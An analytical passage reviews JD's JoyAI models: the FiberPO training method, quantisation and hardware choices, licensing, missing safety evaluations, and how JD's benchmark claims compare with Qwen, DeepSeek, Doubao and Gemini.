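In an invented example comparing FiberPO with a per-token limit, an answer has four tokens, a positive advantage, and log-ratios of 0.26, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.34. The per-token method stops at a ratio of 1.2. FiberPO has a clip limit of 0.05 and a budget of 0.25.

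| Log-ratio | Ratio | After a per-token clip | Distance from the mean of 0.30 | FiberPO's *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.30 | 1.20 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.34 | 1.40 | 1.20 | +0.04 | 1.09 |

All four ratios exceed 1.2, so the per-token clip sets them to the same value and the tokens stop contributing to the update. FiberPO measures each token against the mean of 0.30. Every token is within 0.04 of that mean, so the clip preserves their differences.

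The gate then acts on the shared movement. The mean of 0.30 is over the budget of 0.25 but below 0.3125, where the gate closes, so *g* = 5 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.05. Because *g* falls as the mean rises, the update now pushes all four probabilities back down, even though the advantage is positive. With a budget of 0.35, the gate would not have acted on the mean, and training would have continued on all four tokens.

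Li and colleagues present this backward push as an advantage over GRPO and GSPO, which can only stop or weaken an update. But it will rarely happen with real answers, because it applies only in a zone of width *C*/*T*. That width is 0.0625 in the four-token case and 0.00005 for an answer of 5,000 tokens. Nearly every long answer that exceeds its budget will skip the zone and land where the gate is zero. There, *G* no longer includes the shared movement and depends only on the differences between tokens.

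The theory doesn't supply the budgets either. An older method, TRPO, derives a safe update size from how heavily training discounts later rewards. Language models are usually trained without a discount, and Li and colleagues prove that the safe size is then zero, which would prevent any learning. FiberPO keeps the form of the limit and leaves its size as a setting to tune. It guarantees only that, while the updated model is still close to the old one, the update points in almost the same direction as it would with no limits.

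### The test on mathematics

JD compared the three methods by training the post-DPO model on a public set of mathematics problems and measuring its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. With FiberPO, accuracy rose from 0.668 to 0.786, or about three and a half more problems, while the average answer shortened by 43%, from 7,902 to 4,543 tokens. Shorter answers make the model cheaper to run, which was JD's aim.

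GRPO collapsed after step 60. Its answers shrank even more, to 2,216 tokens, but accuracy fell and word choice lost almost all its variety. GSPO stagnated. Its answers stayed at 7,380 to 8,870 tokens, and its word choice grew more scattered. Xue and colleagues attribute both failures to each method lacking half of the limit. GRPO doesn't control the drift of the whole answer, and GSPO doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones within it. The measurements fit that explanation, but JD didn't check it more directly by testing FiberPO with one of its two parts switched off.

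The comparison also tests the older methods under difficult conditions. JD left out the usual stabilizing techniques, such as special handling of overlong answers, and started from a model whose answers had already become less varied through earlier training. It reports no repeated runs. FiberPO was clearly steadier under these conditions, but a carefully tuned GRPO might have done much better than the version tested.

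The downloadable model went through a different run, which mixed mathematics with coding, general knowledge, instruction following and other subjects. Xue and colleagues write that the model improved in every subject, but they publish no scores from before and after this run, so FiberPO's contribution to the finished model is unknown.

### Choosing a version

The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is roughly the total number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Quantised versions store each parameter with fewer bits, so they need less memory but lose a little accuracy.

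| Version | Bits | Memory for weights | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, or Base | 16 | 98 GB | Two 80 GB cards |
| FP8, or either of two INT8 versions | 8 | 49 GB | One 80 GB card |
| INT4 | 4 | 25 GB | One card with 32 GB or more |
| GGUF | Varies | About 25 GB at 4 bits | A personal computer with ample memory |

These estimates cover only the weights. Long inputs and simultaneous users need more memory, and 4-bit files are slightly larger than the formula gives because they also store scaling factors. A 24 GB graphics card is slightly too small to hold the INT4 version.

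For a company with one 80 GB card, FP8 is the sensible first choice. JD's *Model Deployment Guide* includes an example of running the FP8 model on a single card with vLLM. In JD's tests, FP8 raised throughput by 17% with almost no loss of accuracy, while a 4-bit format raised it by 28% but lost 1.2% in accuracy. With multi-token prediction added, FP8 ran 1.81 times as fast as the plain 16-bit model, and the 4-bit format ran 1.96 times as fast. The extra speed hardly justifies going down to 4 bits, so INT4 makes sense mainly when memory is short.

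The technical report describes INT8 as compatible with some AI accelerators, so it is mainly an option for hardware that can't handle FP8. The GGUF version runs in llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for personal computers, according to Mingke977's notice. The Base version hasn't been trained as an assistant and is useful only to developers who want to train it further. Users who don't want to host the model can pay for access through JD's cloud service.

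JD's headline figure for multi-token prediction is a speed-up of 1.87 times over the same model with the feature turned off, measured on one benchmark. The model card, JD's *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, lists a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times. In the test behind the headline figure, JoyAI-LLM Flash produced 4,241 tokens per second on one accelerator card, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced 5,428 with a smaller speed-up. Tokens per second is therefore a more useful comparison for buyers than the speed-up.

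JD licenses the weights and code under a "Modified MIT License". The standard MIT licence allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. JD doesn't explain the modification in the model card. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, records that Moonshot used the same label for Kimi K2, whose licence required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. JD's condition may be different, so a company should read the licence file before building a product on the model.

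### Safety information

The technical report describes safety measures at several points in training. JD blocked known malicious websites, removed personal information, and used a classifier to detect "policy-prohibited" content in the web data. It included safety prompts in fine-tuning and DPO. Another model graded each example of terminal use on safety as well as correctness.

Neither the report nor the model card contains a safety evaluation. The report's 18 benchmarks for the finished model cover knowledge, mathematics, code, following instructions, long inputs and agent tasks. AlignBench, despite its name, mainly measures how well a model answers questions in Chinese. JD gives no figures for how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, or whether instructions hidden in a web page can take over an agent built on the model. JD also doesn't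 define the policy behind its classifier, so developers can't tell which topics the classifier removed.

JD recommends using JoyAI-LLM Flash for agents. The most serious gap for that use is the lack of a test of how the model handles hidden instructions, because an agent with access to a terminal or a customer's account can do damage that a chatbot can't. A company that builds an agent on the model has to do its own testing, and should test the quantised version it plans to use, since JD measured the effect of quantisation only on mathematics, science and coding questions.

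## Checking JoyAI against Qwen and DeepSeek

JD wants customers to value JoyAI for its industry depth rather than for having the best model. In September 2025 JD's chief executive, Xu Ran, expressed the value of AI as "Model × Experience × Industry Depth²", where industry depth means, roughly, how far the AI reaches into a real business. Because the formula squares depth, a company whose model is 20% weaker than a rival's needs only about 12% more depth to draw level. The three terms have no units, however, so nobody can calculate the result.

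JD's managers have kept to this position. In March 2026 the head of JD Technology's AI business said the company sees no point in adding more and more parameters and aims for a balance of speed, easy deployment and accuracy (环球网, *破解“龙虾”高成本困局,AI落地需“技术+场景”双支撑*, 2026). In September Cao Peng, president of JD Cloud, said JD had refined its AI "order by order" in warehouses and delivery stations (*From AI Models to the Physical World*).

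Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 as its largest and most capable model. DeepSeek's advantage is cost. Researchers estimate that its newest model costs less than a hundredth as much to run as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Deutsche Welle's *中國AI競賽再升級 阿里巴巴推出最新模型* (2026).

JD's argument is stronger against DeepSeek, which has no shops or warehouses, than against Alibaba, which runs some of the world's largest online marketplaces and can also claim deep industry experience. The business results are also mixed. During the 2025 Singles' Day sale, JoyAI customer service handled 4.2 billion interactions and resolved 85% of issues, while digital hosts sold goods worth more than 2.3 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Giants Step Up AI Rollouts to Boost Sales* (2025). Analysts still doubted that AI would transform JD's growth. For the 2026 sale, JD reported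 1.8 billion yuan from digital hosts over 14 million hours of livestreaming, or about 130 yuan an hour. The two totals may cover different periods, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

### Rivals that JD also uses and sells

JD has compared its models with Qwen and DeepSeek mainly in benchmark tables. In public, its executives have tended to compare them with other models, such as ByteDance's Doubao and Google's Gemini. In its June 2025 model list, JD compared its 470-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

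One possible reason is that JD does business with both rivals' models. In February 2025, before the JoyAI name existed, JD Cloud let companies build directly on DeepSeek, and its development platform could tune other companies' models as well as JD's own, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud unveils AI advancements at 2025 Cloud City Conference* (2025). JD also uses DeepSeek in its own code reviews. Its programmers submit nearly ten thousand a day, and the system that checks them for security holes and breaches of coding standards runs on JoyAI, DeepSeek and a tool called AutoBots (BestHub's *Unlocking AI Productivity*).

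JD's token marketplace also sells access to Qwen and DeepSeek, so JD can earn money from customers who prefer either one to JoyAI. Sales of token packages grew more than tenfold during the 2026 Singles' Day promotion, and buyers of some Dell and Alienware laptops received a starter package for open-source models on JD's cloud.

### Second place on RBench

JD's best-known ranking comes from RBench, a set of 1,094 graduate-level questions in 108 subjects, which researchers led by Tsinghua University wrote in both English and Chinese. JD described JoyAI 1.0 as second in the world on the strength of it. These are some of the scores that Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RBench*, listed on 24 September 2025:

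| Model | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| JoyAI 1.0 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | 75.3 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 69.6 | 67.3 |

JoyAI leads DeepSeek by 0.4 points, or about four of the 1,094 questions. With that many questions, the standard error of a score near 76% is about 1.3 points, so the top three models are effectively tied. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek and GPT-5 tied for first, and JoyAI came just behind them.

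The lead over Qwen is much too large to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether Qwen ran in its "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The mode may not explain much of the gap, though, since thinking added only one point to DeepSeek-V3.1's average.

A list of 25 models doesn't justify calling JoyAI 1.0 "second in the world." The newest Claude on it was 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the newest Gemini was a 2.0 model from January 2025. It omitted Claude 4, which JD used to run its own agent system on the GAIA benchmark. JoyAI 1.0 may well have been among the best Chinese models that month, but the list doesn't show that it was among the best in the world.

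The leaderboard also does not show who ran the test or whether anyone outside JD could use JoyAI 1.0. Guo and colleagues have published RBench's questions and code, so a developer can run the test alone, and the questions can end up in training data. JD did not offer JoyAI 1.0 for download in 2025, so outsiders could not reproduce the result on their own machines.

The score is more surprising because in June 2025 JD said its largest model had "GPT-4-class performance". GPT-4o scored 52.6 on RBench, almost 24 points below JoyAI 1.0, whose entry is dated 27 July. JoyAI 1.0 was probably a reasoning model, perhaps a successor to the 81B-T1 in the June lineup, but JD would have to confirm that.

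### JoyAI-LLM Flash against Qwen3.5

Outsiders can test JoyAI-LLM Flash because its weights are public. JD said in March 2026 that the model was in the first tier for its size on 19 benchmarks. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* report gives scores for 18 benchmarks, and JD measured nearly all of the scores itself. The closest rival is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The table gives each model's score, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

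| Benchmark | Task | JoyAI-LLM Flash | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 62.6 (24,400) | 57.4 (23,200) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 65.6 (7,300) | 58.0 (11,800) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 72.9 (5,400) | 56.7 (7,000) |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 81.6 (900) | 81.6 (4,000) |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 55.7 (1,300) | 62.0 (3,700) |
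| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 88.7 (600) | 91.5 (800) |
| τ²-Bench | Serving customers with tools | 74.1 (3,000) | 76.6 (2,800) |
| PinchBench | Agent tasks | 82.4 (109,100) | 81.7 (85,900) |

JoyAI-LLM Flash is ahead on ten of the 18 benchmarks, behind on seven and level on one. It is better at code and mathematics, while Qwen scores higher on knowledge tests and on all three Chinese-language tests. The large lead on AIME amounts to about five problems, because the competition has only 30.

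JD's main selling point for JoyAI-LLM Flash is that it needs fewer tokens. It uses far fewer on knowledge questions, matching Qwen on MMLU-Pro with less than a quarter of the tokens. But on agent tasks it uses more tokens than Qwen, 7% more on τ²-Bench and 27% more on PinchBench.

Qwen also produced more tokens per second in JD's own test, which adds to that disadvantage. If those speeds held on other tasks, JoyAI-LLM Flash would need less than a third of Qwen's computing time for an MMLU-Pro question but about 60% more than Qwen for a PinchBench task. By these figures, the model saves the most computing time when answering questions, although JD recommends it for agents.

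JD also overstates JoyAI-LLM Flash's performance on PinchBench. It says the model had the best accuracy of those compared, but in JD's full results Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a larger Alibaba model, scored higher, at 83.7.

### Why the mode matters

All the Qwen scores come from instruct mode, in which a model answers without reasoning at length first. JD included one thinking model for contrast, Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash-Thinking. It scored 92.1 on AIME 2025, 19 points above JoyAI-LLM Flash, but used 26,000 tokens per problem, compared with 5,400 for JoyAI-LLM Flash.

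Comparing instruct modes, as JD did, suits a buyer who needs many cheap answers. But someone with a few hard problems would probably use thinking mode, and JD reports no thinking scores for Qwen, so its table can't show which model is better in that mode.

GLM's other results cast doubt on how well JD tested rival models. GLM scored 74.7 on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, while every instruct model in the table scored above 93. It also fell far behind them on Chinese exam questions. Thinking should not make a model that much worse, so JD's setup may have cut off some of GLM's answers or parsed them incorrectly. On two coding benchmarks, JD replaced its own GLM results with Zhipu's published ones because the two differed substantially. It made no such replacement for Qwen. Qwen's scores may be sound, but someone choosing between the models should rerun a few of the tests.

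The results for the Base versions are similar. JD's scored higher than Qwen3.5's on the MATH benchmark (78.1 against 56.0) but lower on RULER (77.0 against 88.3). Part of the mathematics lead probably comes from the synthetic reasoning text that JD used late in pretraining. Oddly, Qwen3.5's Base version scored below its predecessor's 59.6 on MATH, so the test format may not have suited it.

DeepSeek appears only in the speed test, not in the accuracy tables, although JD used its models to write training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 1,958 tokens per second on eight cards. Per card, that is about a seventeenth of JoyAI-LLM Flash's speed. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is a far larger model, and the test's 64 simultaneous requests may be too few to keep eight cards busy. The test shows that a small model needs less hardware to run, but it didn't measure which model answers better.

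### The rivals in late 2026

These comparisons have aged quickly. Alibaba has moved from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 in the sizes that compete with JoyAI-LLM Flash. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

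A language model with 48 billion parameters doesn't compete with those flagships. JD has recently promoted other kinds of model, especially JoyAI-VL-Interaction, which has 8 billion parameters. It watches live video and decides when to speak, whereas an ordinary video assistant waits for a question. It can also pass a hard task to a larger model and keep watching.

### The blind test against Doubao and Gemini

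Duan Nan, a JD vice president, said in September that the model had won 77.6% of comparisons with Doubao's video-call assistant and 87.9% of those with Gemini's, according to 新智元's *重磅！力压Gemini，中国开源全新交互AI模型* (2026). The figures come from a test on 58 videos described in JD's paper *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026). Five language-model researchers rated each system's answers for quality and timing without knowing which system had produced them.

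| Opponent | JoyAI wins | Ties | JoyAI losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 45 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini | 51 | 6 | 1 |

The results are too lopsided to be due to chance, but they owe a good deal to the choice of tasks. JD picked six kinds of task in what its researchers call the "advantage zone" of this type of model, such as raising an alarm when something happens or counting events as they occur. An assistant that waits for questions will do badly at these however capable it is. JD's researchers say they expect both rivals to be stronger in ordinary conversation and general knowledge.

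Some of the conditions also favoured JD. Doubao ends the call after about five minutes without speech, and Gemini after a little over two, so in around half of the nine memory tests neither was still connected when the question came. Leaving out the memory tests barely changes the result, however. JoyAI would win 38 of 49 comparisons with Doubao and 44 of 49 with Gemini. The way the systems received the videos could matter more. JD streamed them directly to its own model but had to play them to the two apps. If the apps received the videos through a phone camera, small subtitles would have been harder to read.

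JD built JoyAI-VL-Interaction from a model in the same family as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing the two is the best way to measure what JD added. Across 26 video benchmarks, JoyAI-VL-Interaction averages 57.3 and Qwen3-VL-8B averages 53.9. The gain is about five points on finding when an event happens and seven on following live video, but much smaller on general understanding. JD's training improved the model's handling of time, as JD intended.

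### How well it handles timing

JoyAI-VL-Interaction still has much room to improve on a second test, SVI-Bench, which scores whole interactions from 0 to 100. It scored 53.6 overall, while the four other systems all scored below 26. It scored only 29 for speaking up when an event called for it, though this was the best result of the five. It had the worst score, 55, for staying quiet when nothing called for a response. The quieter systems scored high on silence largely because they said little.

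These weaknesses matter for the glasses JD showed at its September conference, which run the model and warn blind people of obstacles. A missed warning could injure the wearer, and constant chatter could lead them to ignore important warnings. A score of 29 on SVI-Bench is a good reason to test whether people can walk safely down a street with the glasses before selling them, though the benchmark doesn't measure this itself.

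Outside evidence partly supports JD's emphasis on timing. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 17 assistants that guide simulated people through cooking, housework and phone settings. When every model had the same short delay, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at cooking, guiding 60.9% of the tasks to completion in time. When the researchers counted real response times, so that correct advice could arrive after the user had already made the mistake, Gemini's rate fell to 33.1% and Meta's Muse Glimmer took the lead with 42.7%.

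However, the four open-weight streaming models, which are built for live video and are the closest in type to JD's, completed only 2% to 24% of the cooking tasks, even with the fixed delay. One of them was MiniCPM-o 4.5, which JD's model beat easily on SVI-Bench. JoyAI-VL-Interaction was not among the 17 assistants tested, so how it would perform is unknown. Zheng and colleagues have published their code, so JD or anyone else could test the model.

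### World models, medicine and apps

JD also claims a lead in world models, saying in its text in 财经网 that JoyAI-Echo WM came first on the navigation part of the WBench benchmark with 81.6 points. 新智元 gives 81.7 but places the model only "among the top", and says JD released it as open source. *EchoWM* (2026), the model's own paper, puts both the full version and a faster one at the top of its comparison, with 81.0 for the faster version and 74.7 for a rival, ABot-World.

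The small differences in score hardly matter. The test covers 158 cases of moving through a generated scene, so it measures how well the model responds to a user's controls and keeps the scene consistent. The faster version's lowest score, 70.1, appears to be for physical plausibility, the quality a warehouse robot would need most. A lead in navigation is therefore weak evidence that the model could help train such a robot.

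JD says that JoyAI-Med 3.0 reads 3D medical scans nearly 15 percentage points more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Xu Ran's formula favours this sort of comparison, because the model is specialised and works inside JD's own health business. But a specialised model should beat a general one at the task it was built for, so a hospital would learn more from a comparison with other medical imaging systems or with radiologists.

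JD and Alibaba also compete for consumers, and Alibaba's app uses the Qwen name. JD reported that nearly 80 million people used its AI shopping advice during Singles' Day 2026. Use was most likely that high because JD put its assistant, Dongdong, inside its main shopping app. For its separate digital-human app, JD said only that daily use peaked at more than five times the normal level, which doesn't show how many people used it. The new JoyAI app, the personal agent, is too recent for a useful comparison with Qwen's.
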